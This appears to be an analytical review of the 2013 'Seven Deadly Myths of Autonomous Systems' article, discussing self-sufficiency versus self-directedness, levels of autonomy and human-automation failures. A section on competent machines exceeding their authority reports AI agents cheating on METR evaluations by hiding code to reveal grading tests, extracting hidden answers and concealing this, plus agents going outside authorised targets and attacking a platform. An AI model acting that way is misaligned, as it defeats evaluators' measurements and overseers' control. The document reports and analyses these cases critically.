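# The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems": the 2013 Argument and How It Has Held Up

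## The 2013 article and the beliefs it attacks

An autonomous system, in common usage, is a machine that acts without continuous human direction. People apply the phrase to military drones, planetary rovers, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued that the phrase is a misnomer, and that the thinking behind it leads engineers to build machines that work badly with people. They described seven beliefs about autonomy as myths and answered each one.

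The article appeared in the May/June 2013 issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, in a regular column on human-centred computing. Its authors were Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson, research scientists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University. Bradshaw and Hoffman also edited the column with Ken Ford.

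Their field is cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines think and act together in demanding jobs such as flying an airliner or running a power plant. Its practitioners study the whole work system, which is the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together do a job, and how a new machine changes the rest of it. In a drone patrol, the work system includes the aircraft, the crew at a ground station, the mechanics, the analysts who read the video and the rules on who may order a strike. The crew exercise supervisory control when they watch the aircraft fly a programmed route and step in when needed. Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines, such as deciding that software will land the aircraft and a person will release the weapons. Researchers took up function allocation around the Second World War, when they tried to list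 what people do well and what machines do well. Much of the 2013 article criticises designers who go no further than that list.

### The report behind the article

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) prompted the article. In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, to form a task force on autonomy. His terms of reference favoured autonomy. He wanted "new opportunities for more aggressive application of autonomy" and a plan for realising its battlefield potential as fast as possible. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory chaired the task force.

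In July 2012 the task force reported that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. Proven software could already handle takeoff and landing, flight between waypoints and the return to base after a lost radio link, but the services used it on only some aircraft. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch raw video, when existing software would have let a single part-time operator handle several drones. The task force blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and the wartime rush to field prototypes before anyone had worked out the training. It also blamed the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, a fear that in some cases slowed adoption.

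The Board told the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy", the ranked scales that run from manual control to full automation, because it thought they focused attention on the computer at the expense of the operator's work with it. It was not asking for less autonomy, and outsiders read the report as a call for more. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, titled its notice of the report's release *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

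Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the Board here, although their title could suggest otherwise. They call it "essential" to go on making machines more active, adaptive and functional. They object that designers pursue only independence, when a machine also has to work well with people. Their emphasis does differ from the Board's. The Board worried mainly that misunderstandings about autonomy keep useful machines out of service, while Bradshaw and colleagues worried that the same misunderstandings lead people to use badly designed ones.

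The two documents are less independent than they look. Woods sat on the Board's task force, but "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" does not mention this when it commends the task force's work and quotes its conclusions at length. The Board also cited Woods's publications. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two separate opinions would be. It still carries some weight, because the task force also included retired generals, a retired admiral and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, who had no obvious stake in Woods's theories.

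### The seven myths

In the authors' own wording, trimmed slightly in the second and sixth, the beliefs are these:

1. "'Autonomy' is unidimensional." Autonomy is a single quality, and a machine simply has more or less of it.
2. "Levels of autonomy" are "a useful scientific grounding for the development of autonomous system roadmaps." Planners can rank machines on one scale and aim for the next rung.
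3. "Autonomy is a widget." It is a component that engineers can build separately and bolt on to a vehicle.
4. "Autonomous systems are autonomous." A machine that has earned the label can look after itself wherever its owners put it.
5. "Once achieved, full autonomy obviates the need for human-machine collaboration." When a machine can do the whole job, nobody has to design for people working alongside it.
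6. With more autonomy, machines "will work as simple substitutes (or multipliers) of human capability." A machine takes over a task, or speeds it up, and the rest of the work stays as it was.
7. "'Full autonomy' is not only possible, but is always desirable." Engineers can take the human out altogether, and should.

The title alludes to the seven deadly sins, which the authors say were deadly partly because committing one leads to committing others. They think one belief about autonomy leads to another in the same way. Someone who thinks autonomy is a single quantity will want to measure it on a single scale. Such a scale treats quite different kinds of work as equivalent, which encourages the idea that a machine can simply replace a person. Someone who thinks autonomy is a component will consider any machine that contains it autonomous, whatever the situation. People in authority who believe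 this then focus on autonomy problems and autonomy fixes. The belief that full autonomy ends the need for collaboration leads to the slogan "all we need is more autonomy", which the authors argue leads to the grander idea that designers can leave out human factors.

The chain ends in a loop. Engineers design a machine as a simple substitute for a person, and it disrupts the work around it in ways they had not considered. They try to fix this by adding more autonomous functions designed in the same way, which makes the disruption worse. "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" calls this adding clumsy automation to clumsy automation.

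The loop is the most useful part of the argument because it could be checked against the history of actual projects. But the article traces no programme in which a team slid from one of these beliefs to the next, and it leaves some links unexplained, such as how a belief in levels would produce a belief in widgets. The beliefs in the chain are mostly compatible with one another, but it is a conjecture that engineers actually come to make mistakes this way. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014), by Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, returned to the theme, taking "deadly" literally and applying the list to Patriot missile fratricides. Another column that year contrasted the myths with "cardinal virtues" of human-machine teamwork.

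### What support the claims need

The seven refutations need different kinds of support. Three are conceptual and concern whether autonomy is one thing, whether it is a component, and whether "autonomous systems" deserve the name. These questions are about what "autonomy" means and whether its uses are consistent, so a good distinction or counterexample can settle them, and measurement contributes little.

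"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" disputes the usefulness of levels of autonomy for one purpose, planning future machines. A scale that misleads engineers when they plan a development programme might still help a regulator decide who is liable for a crash.

The beliefs about collaboration and substitution can be tested most directly against technology that came after 2013. A machine that ran for years in a difficult setting with nobody working alongside it would be evidence against the article, as would one that took over a task and left the surrounding jobs as they were.

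The belief about full autonomy combines two claims, that it is possible and that it is always desirable. Whether it is possible depends on the state of the technology and on how much "full" has to cover. Whether it is desirable also depends on what people want from the work and on who bears the consequences when something fails. The word "always" makes the second claim easy to refute, since one counterexample is enough. The word "obviates" in the belief about collaboration is similarly strong. The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems" is more moderate than the beliefs it attacks. It calls full autonomy in the simplistic sense "barely possible" and accepts that minimising human involvement makes sense for some manufacturing jobs. Most planners probably have in mind something closer to a milder belief, that more capable machines usually need fewer people around them, which could be true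 even if the strong versions are false.

The article is an essay with no data of its own, and it relies on earlier studies for its empirical claims. Its main evidence is a table that compares eight promised benefits of automation with what the authors call actual experience. In one row, for example, the promise is that automation will free people by taking work off them, and the reply is that it creates new mental work, often at the wrong moments. The table contains no numbers and comes from a 1997 handbook chapter that Woods wrote with Nadine Sarter and Charles Billings. At least twelve of the 22 works in the reference list are by one or more of the article's four authors. That is common enough in a column by people who helped to build a field, and it does not make the studies wrong, but a reader who wants independent confirmation has to look elsewhere.

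### Who held these beliefs

The article names few people who hold the beliefs it attacks, so it risks refuting views that nobody holds. Against the idea that autonomy is one thing, it cites two groups of researchers who define it differently. This shows that researchers disagree about the word, but hardly shows that people commonly believe it has a single meaning. The article gives better evidence that people hoped to do without human workers, citing a US Navy programme that began from the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews.

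For the rest, the article relies on the Defense Science Board, which had watched the military services at work. The Board described the services, and even separate groups within one service, spending significant time and money on definitions of autonomy. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found planners turning a vocabulary from the 1970s into development schedules. The complaint that people treat autonomy as a "widget" also comes from the Board, as does the word itself. Because Woods helped write the Board's account, it is worth checking against what the planners themselves wrote.

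Two documents from 2011 largely bear it out. In *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), Bobby Junker of the Office of Naval Research presented slides for the steering council he led, which coordinated the Pentagon's research on autonomy. For machines that depend on people to support them, he gave the goal as "Minimize supporting humans" and the optimum level as "Zero". Another slide arranged machine behaviour under the heading "Levels of Autonomy", and the final end state, some time after 2020, was "Fully autonomous operations with periodic need for update". These slides very clearly express the view that the 2013 article attacks. But they also include a second track, for machines that support a person, where the optimum was a system that "understands human intent". Junker also listed both too much and too little trust in autonomy as problems.

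The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) is mixed in the same way. It has a table of four levels, from "Human Operated" to "Fully Autonomous", and it gives reduced reliance on human operators and analysts as "the goal of autonomy". The planners had a practical reason, since the Air Force estimated that it needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 round-the-clock drone patrols going, and budgets left little room for more staff. But the roadmap immediately gives another version of the goal, letting the operator "work the mission" instead of "work the system". On the page before, it warns that automated help "changes the nature of the task itself". It credits this point to an essay by the psychologist Donald Norman, in a book that Bradshaw had edited, and the 2013 article has a nearly identical sentence. So the lesson about substitution had reached the Pentagon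 before the article came out, though it evidently had not persuaded planners to drop the four levels.

Even the Board wanted the savings it expected from autonomy, with one operator managing several aircraft and fewer maintenance staff. Directly after listing these hopes, it cautioned against the "Substitution Myth". The two positions are compatible, since a machine can change the work around it and still leave fewer people doing it. These papers show that senior US defence planners ranked machines by level and aimed to remove people from their operation. None of the papers claims that full autonomy is always desirable, and the absolute wording of that belief comes from the 2013 article.

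## Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people use the word "autonomy" in two senses. The first myth is the belief that it is a single thing that everyone understands. One sense is self-sufficiency, which is how far a person or machine can do a given task without help. French speakers use *autonome* this way for someone who can live independently. The other sense is self-directedness, which is how far someone or something is free, or allowed, to act without outside control. An "autonomous region" has this kind of autonomy because its national government leaves it to run its own affairs. A seventeen-year-old who drives well but whose parents keep the car keys is self-sufficient at driving but not self-directed. Her ten-year-old brother would be self-directed if he found the keys, but he doesn't know how to drive.

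Engineers who confuse self-sufficiency with self-directedness can mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. They may treat a successful demonstration as reason enough to stop supervising a machine, or treat a lack of supervision as a sign that it works.

### Why neither implies the other

Bradshaw and colleagues consider it evident that self-sufficiency and self-directedness are separate, and they spend only a couple of sentences on the distinction, although the rest of their case depends on it.

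Freedom from control does not imply competence. People free a machine from control when they stop sending it commands, stop checking its work, or give up the right to overrule it. None of these changes alters the machine's sensors or software, so a machine that couldn't do the job under supervision still can't do it alone. It may do worse, since the supervisors were probably catching some of its mistakes.

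A competent machine is also not necessarily free to act on its own. When people decide how much authority to give a machine, they consider its skill, how much harm a failure would do, and who would have to answer for it. Bradshaw and colleagues stress that only people bear responsibility for the consequences, which gives those people a reason to restrict even a machine that performs well.

Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can still be strongly linked in practice. *Autonomy*, a chapter on software agents by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, compares the situation to employment, where employers give employees more freedom in a task the more they trust them to do it correctly. If most organisations behave like this, competent machines will usually also have more freedom, and a single scale will describe most cases adequately. The exceptions matter a lot because they include machines that people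 trust too much and capable machines that people underuse.

### The four corners

Bradshaw and colleagues plot self-sufficiency from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top, and they label each corner of the diagram with a problem.

The bottom left corner, where self-sufficiency and self-directedness are both low, is labeled "burden". A bomb-disposal robot that an operator drives by joystick is an example. It keeps the operator away from the blast, but every movement of its arm takes the operator's attention. Relieving people of this kind of work is a major reason for building more capable machines.

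The bottom right corner is "under-reliance", where people let a machine do less than it could. "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" gives NASA's early Mars rovers as an example. The rovers could act on their own to some extent, but a failure would have been very expensive and NASA didn't fully trust them, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth. Similarly, the Defense Science Board complained that the services left proven landing software off many drones.

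NASA may have been too cautious with its rovers, but leaving some of their abilities unused doesn't show that it was. Suppose that letting a rover choose its own route saves one day, and that a crash would end a mission with 400 useful days left. The rover should then choose its own route only if doing so adds less than a 1 in 400 chance of a crash. If it added a 1 in 200 chance, the rover would still be impressively competent, but the engineers would be right to steer it themselves. To accuse NASA of under-reliance, a critic needs to know roughly how often the rovers would have failed, and the article gives no figures and cites no source for the episode.

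"Over-trust", at the top left, means letting a machine act more freely than its abilities justify. A driver who reads messages while a lane-keeping system steers has left the whole job of driving to the system. If the system can follow painted lines but can't recognise a lorry stopped across the road, neither the system nor the driver is checking for that hazard.

The top right corner, "not well understood", contains machines that are both capable and free. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to move up the diagonal toward this corner by raising competence and freedom together, but they warn that people often can't work with such a machine because they can't see what it is doing. Woods calls this "strong silent automation". The machine is strong because it can do a lot without help, and silent because it doesn't give people the signals they need to understand it, anticipate its next action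 or redirect it.

Donald Norman, whom *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* cites here, gave a good example in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1990). In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, and the crew didn't realise how large the correction had become. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. The autopilot had been doing its job well for most of that time, but a human co-pilot would presumably have told the crew that the controls needed more and more force.

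So every corner of the diagram has problems. A machine with a perfect balance between competence and freedom can still be a bad partner, which is why Bradshaw and colleagues say that autonomy has "at least" two dimensions. They also tell designers to keep this balance by moving up at 45 degrees, but neither axis has units, so nobody can say how much freedom equals a given amount of competence. The rover calculation suggests that the right amount of freedom also depends on the stakes, which the diagram doesn't show.

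### Possible, permitted and obligatory actions

Bradshaw had already published a more fine-grained account with different co-authors in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004). This paper distinguishes the individual actions an agent can perform in its present situation from those it is permitted to perform and those it is obliged to perform. People can adjust the agent's autonomy by changing any of these, for example by giving it a new tool, withdrawing a permission, or adding a duty to report.

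Possibility corresponds roughly to self-sufficiency, and permission to self-directedness. Obligation has no counterpart on the diagram, and I think that's a real loss.

 A machine can respect every prohibition and still fail by leaving something out.

A company might use an AI agent to maintain its software, including a billing program that sometimes charges customers twice. The company can choose a weak or a strong model for the agent. It can also choose strict permissions, which require an engineer to approve every edit and command, or loose ones, which let the agent change the live program without review.

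| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict permissions | Burden: the engineer rewrites most of what the agent proposes. | Under-reliance: the engineer approves forty sound commands one at a time. |
| Loose permissions | Over-trust: the agent stops the double charges by switching off billing for some customers. | Not well understood: the agent fixes the fault by restructuring the payment code, and nobody on the team knows what changed. |

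The company can move between the rows by editing a permissions file and between the columns by swapping the model, and it can make either change without the other. This separates the two qualities more cleanly than is possible with a rover.

Competence and permission are different things, but changing one can change the other. If the strict permissions stop the agent from running the program's tests, it can't check its own repairs and will get fewer of them right. The company has then made the agent less self-sufficient by making it less self-directed.

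The 2004 distinctions add some detail. If the agent holds a password that lets it delete the customer records, deletion is possible even though the company hasn't permitted it. The company does permit the agent to run tests and describe its changes, and could make both obligatory. The strong model with loose permissions may have broken no rule when it restructured the payment code, but an obligation to explain the changes would have saved the team a lot of trouble.

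### Self-sufficient at what?

One objection to the scheme is that self-sufficiency isn't a single quality either. A machine that needs no help with one task may be useless at another, so it has no single position on the horizontal axis.

Recent language models illustrate this. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which is 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167. Astra is therefore the weaker model for the billing job, even though it ranks higher overall.

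The best-known attempt to measure something like self-sufficiency comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time that a person needs. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h the chance of success is one half, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Someone who wants more reliability has to accept shorter tasks. If b were 1, for example, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long, or three hours.

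In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists horizons that rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but a horizon still describes a model's performance on a particular collection of tasks.

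That collection leaves out much of ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from such work: a computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents. He concludes that the benchmark says almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This seems too strong, because the horizon has consistently separated older models from newer ones. For the 2013 argument, the more important gap is that a model can reach a long horizon without having to coordinate with anyone. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work inside OpenAI, and that their horizon there at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, so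 his findings may not apply to other companies.

Bradshaw and colleagues could accept this objection. Elsewhere in the article they describe self-sufficiency as relative to a situation, and a designer could draw a separate diagram for each task. That works for a machine with a few jobs, but a general-purpose model would need thousands of diagrams, which would no longer give a simple picture. The objection therefore supports their claim that autonomy isn't one thing, but weakens the idea that two numbers are enough to describe a machine.

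### Machines that set their own goals

Bradshaw and colleagues seem to have misclassified one of their two groups of researchers. They say that Luck and colleagues think of autonomy as self-sufficiency, but Luck and colleagues define it as the ability to generate one's own goals, which seems closer to self-directedness.

In Luck and colleagues' theory, by contrast, an autonomous agent has motivations, which are standing preferences that give rise to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. An agent that only adopts goals from others isn't autonomous, however skilled it is. They also write that autonomy "is not the same as independence", because an agent can set its own goal and then need help to achieve it.

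A robot that sets itself the goal of recharging but needs a person to plug it in would be autonomous under Luck and colleagues' definition, but not self-sufficient. A calculator is self-sufficient at arithmetic but has no goals of its own. Bradshaw and colleagues could answer that generating goals is an ability and so belongs with the machine's other abilities. But their definition of self-sufficiency concerns doing without help, and Luck and colleagues explicitly allow an autonomous machine to have help.

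Self-directedness is a closer fit, since Luck and colleagues also start from the Greek for self-government, but it is still imperfect because a prisoner can form goals without being free to pursue them. It may be better to treat the source of a machine's goals as separate from both its competence and its freedom. In the billing example, even under the loosest permissions, the company supplies the goal and the agent works out only the steps towards it.

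Luck and colleagues also report that the other group, Brainov and Hexmoor, distinguished between autonomy from the user, autonomy from the environment and autonomy from a group of other agents. Bradshaw and colleagues class all three as self-directedness, although coping with an unpredictable environment sounds more like self-sufficiency. These small classification errors don't support the first myth. If anything, they suggest that "autonomy" has more senses than Bradshaw and colleagues allow.

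### Competent machines that exceed their authority

More seriously, the diagram has no clear place for a capable machine that goes beyond what people have authorised. Bradshaw and colleagues describe people restricting a machine by taking manual control or adding an automated policy that blocks harmful actions, and they assume that the restriction works. This was reasonable for a rover, which could not look for ways around its instructions.

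It is a poor assumption for recent AI agents. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

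METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Some of the spread is unrelated to the meaning of autonomy. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the set are designed to take 16 hours or more, so any estimate in that range rests on very little evidence, and discarding the cheating attempts removed some of that evidence.

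But even with more long tasks, someone would still have to decide whether cheating counts as success. If it does, the score measures how often the model gets the required result by any means. If it counts as failure, the score depends on both skill and keeping to the rules, so a low score could come from a model that can't do the work or from one that can but cheats. An employer would want to know which, since the first needs more ability and the second needs tighter control. METR's standard method is a sensible convention, but its single number can't distinguish the two cases.

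METR has newer evidence than the June figures. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

OpenAI has tried to directly measure its models' tendency to exceed their authority. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go outside the authorised target to complete it. In announcing its next flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went outside the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a company's own test of its own product, and a perfect score doesn't establish how Astra behaves elsewhere. Still, it seems right to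 measure staying within scope separately from competence, as this test does.

OpenAI's decision about the next version shows why the distinction matters. The company abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If that account is right, OpenAI held the model back at least partly because of what the model did with its abilities, not because it lacked them.

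Where such a model belongs on the diagram depends on what the vertical axis measures. If it measures the authority that people have granted, an unreleased model belongs near the bottom right, under "under-reliance", and the natural remedy would be to give it more freedom. If it measures the freedom that the model actually takes, the model belongs at the top right, under "not well understood", and the remedy would be better communication. Neither remedy would help much. "Over-trust" comes closest in ordinary language, but Bradshaw and colleagues reserve that corner for machines whose abilities fall short.

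The problem comes from defining self-directedness as both being free to act and being allowed to act. These are the same for a machine that stays within its limits. The 2004 account handles the problem better because it can describe an action as possible but not permitted. It would only need an added record of what the machine actually did. Better displays alone wouldn't be enough. Woods's strong silent machine leaves people uninformed because its designers neglected to give it useful signals, whereas METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

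### How many dimensions?

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) independently draw a similar distinction. They borrow it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who separated negative freedom, the absence of external constraints, from positive freedom, which they describe as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. These correspond closely to self-directedness and self-sufficiency, respectively.

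They then describe AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity is how complicated the agent's goals are, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They use these dimensions to profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well but does nothing else. A single autonomy score would hide this important difference from a general-purpose assistant, but a profile can show it. Including generality also partly answers the objection that self-sufficiency varies by task.

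None of the four dimensions specifically covers whether an agent respects the limits of its authority. Within the dimension of autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly combine the two things that Berlin's distinction separates. Their lowest grade, "no autonomy", is for a system that depends entirely on its principal (the person or people it acts for) for its ability to act and can act only as the principal dictates. The grade doesn't fit a capable rover under minute-by-minute command, which acts only as dictated but doesn't depend entirely on its principal for its ability to act. They adapted their grades from the levels that engineers use to rank driving automation, the kind of scale that Bradshaw and colleagues criticize in their second myth.

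## Whether autonomy can be ranked in levels

The second myth is that levels of autonomy give planners a scientific basis for deciding what to build next. Bradshaw and colleagues thought they hardly needed to argue against it, because they had just argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions. But that argument only rules out a single scale for autonomy as a whole. Engineers could still rank machines by self-directedness alone and measure competence separately. So the usefulness of levels depends on what they rank and what people do with the ranking.

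### Ten ways to share a decision

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could control an underwater vehicle, its sensors and its mechanical arms from a distance. No robot of the time could search the seabed and recover objects alone. The practical choice was to give the operator some help from a computer, while people kept the planning and the important decisions. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways in which a person and a computer could share a single decision. In simplified form, they are:

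1. The person decides everything, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one.
4. The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
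8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The levels on the list don't all measure the same thing. Levels 1 to 6 mostly concern who chooses and who can object, while levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how much the person finds out afterwards. The list is harmless as a description of possibilities, but a planner who treats level 10 as the goal is aiming partly at less communication, which is how a machine becomes what Woods calls "strong and silent".

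### From vocabulary to roadmap

The Defense Science Board believed that Pentagon planners had done this, mostly through popular versions of Sheridan's work. It called the result unproductive for two reasons.

One objection was that the planners had misunderstood what the levels were for. Sheridan wanted them to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time during a mission, but the planners treated them as milestones of increasing difficulty. A requirement such as "level 5 by 2018" gives an engineer very little to work with, because it doesn't specify which actions a drone should propose, to whom, or how long that person has to answer.

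The other reason was that the roadmaps left out research on how missions unfold. A mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A patrol drone might hold its altitude without approval (level 7), suggest a route around a storm (level 3) and leave the choice of what to film entirely to its crew (level 1). The drone is then at three levels at once, and the crew may change one of them a minute later.

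The Board also blamed roadmaps of this kind for brittle designs, which adapt poorly to new missions and need extra staff to fill the gaps. That is plausible, since a team working towards a list of computer functions may neglect the displays and tools that operators need. But in its discussion of levels, the Board doesn't name any vehicle that went wrong because its planners used a scale, so it hasn't really shown the link.

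The Board still placed autonomy on a single scale, describing it as "a continuum" from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. A continuum has no distinct steps, but it still runs from less autonomy to more. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and deny that there is always a fact about which of two machines is more autonomous.

The Board proposed that designers ask three questions about a system instead of assigning it a level. The first is which decisions the software supports, from the vehicle operator's up to the mission commander's. The second is how the division of work changes between takeoff, the main part of the mission and landing. The third is what the system loses with each improvement, such as adaptability when it gains more precise results in familiar situations. These are better questions than "which level?", but they don't produce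 a number that a manager can put on a chart, which probably helps explain why levels have survived.

### Seven more objections

Bradshaw and colleagues quote the Board's argument approvingly and add seven reasons of their own, each only a few sentences long. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" first argues that a single scale treats reasoning, deciding and acting as interchangeable, and does the same with a task and the teamwork around it. This is a good objection to giving a whole machine one number, but designers can meet much of it by using several scales. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that marks possible tumours on a scan and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor would score high on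 analysis and low on choosing an action. The 2013 article doesn't discuss this approach.

The objection about order is more fundamental. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher" on the scale, and that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. They give no worked example, but two underwater vehicles that recover flight recorders can provide one. A typical dive lasts six hours, of which half an hour is spent lifting the recorder and the rest travelling and searching.

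| | Travel and searching | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | Level 7: chooses its own route and reports it afterwards | Level 2: lists possible grips, and the operator chooses one |
| Vehicle B | Level 2: lists possible routes, and the operator chooses one | Level 7: chooses its own grip and reports it afterwards |

Vehicle A is more automated at travelling and Vehicle B at lifting, so neither is at least as automated as the other at everything. Averaging the levels doesn't help much. If travel gets a weight w between 0 and 1, the scores are

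A = 7w + 2(1 − w) and B = 2w + 7(1 − w)

and A comes out ahead whenever w is more than one half. Someone who weights by time would set w at 5.5/6, which gives A about 6.6 and B about 2.4. Someone who worries mostly about crushing the recorder might give lifting nine-tenths of the weight, and then A gets 2.5 and B gets 6.5. The vehicles are the same in both calculations, and only the owner's priorities have changed. The average also assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as big as the step from level 6 to level 7, which nothing in the scale supports.

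Some machines can still be compared. A third vehicle at level 7 for both functions would be at least as automated as A or B. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. So Bradshaw and colleagues are right that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", but some rankings are still meaningful.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" argues that designers can't automate a function well without understanding the task, the goals and the setting. A level on its own leaves these out. A car's fuel economy also depends on how and where someone drives, so regulators specify the test used to measure it. A level stated with its conditions would similarly be much less misleading.

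"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" also objects that levels encourage simplistic thinking, for example by making simultaneous activities look like a sequence. This is a claim about how designers think, but the article gives no experimental evidence that people design worse machines after learning about levels. The Board's account of planners who assigned a whole vehicle to one level gives the claim some support.

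The other three objections are that levels don't cover teamwork, don't require a machine to be usable or understandable, and don't help a designer turn an analysis of the work into software. On usability, "The Seven Deadly Myths" contradicts a survey it quotes, which called the level of autonomy perhaps the "most strongly human-centered application" of the concept. These omissions don't make levels faulty as a description, but they do count against the second myth, because someone who bases a development programme on levels is relying on them to cover what matters.

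Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in places such as nuclear control rooms, give an example of the missing guidance in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. When planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate software agents or with one that speaks for them all, and whether the whole crew should be able to hear the conversation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

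### What happens when the automation fails

Levels might still be useful if they predicted how well people perform with a machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of levels on a simulated control task. Researchers at the time hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved, which would improve their situation awareness (their grasp of what the system is doing) and so make it easier for them to take back control.

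The most ambitious test came in 2014, when Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies. Each study had varied how much of a task a machine did and measured performance on that task, along with either performance after the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, reports that with more automation, people did better in routine conditions and had less work, but had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

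Even if the effect is entirely real, it doesn't support the second myth. A planner who raised the level of automation for its own sake would increase the damage from each failure. Suppose a higher level saves a crew 5 minutes per shift, but each failure loses them 10 hours more than it would at the lower level. The higher level is worthwhile only if the automation fails less than once in 120 shifts. The right level depends on how reliable the machine is and how much damage a failure does, and it may well be somewhere in the middle.

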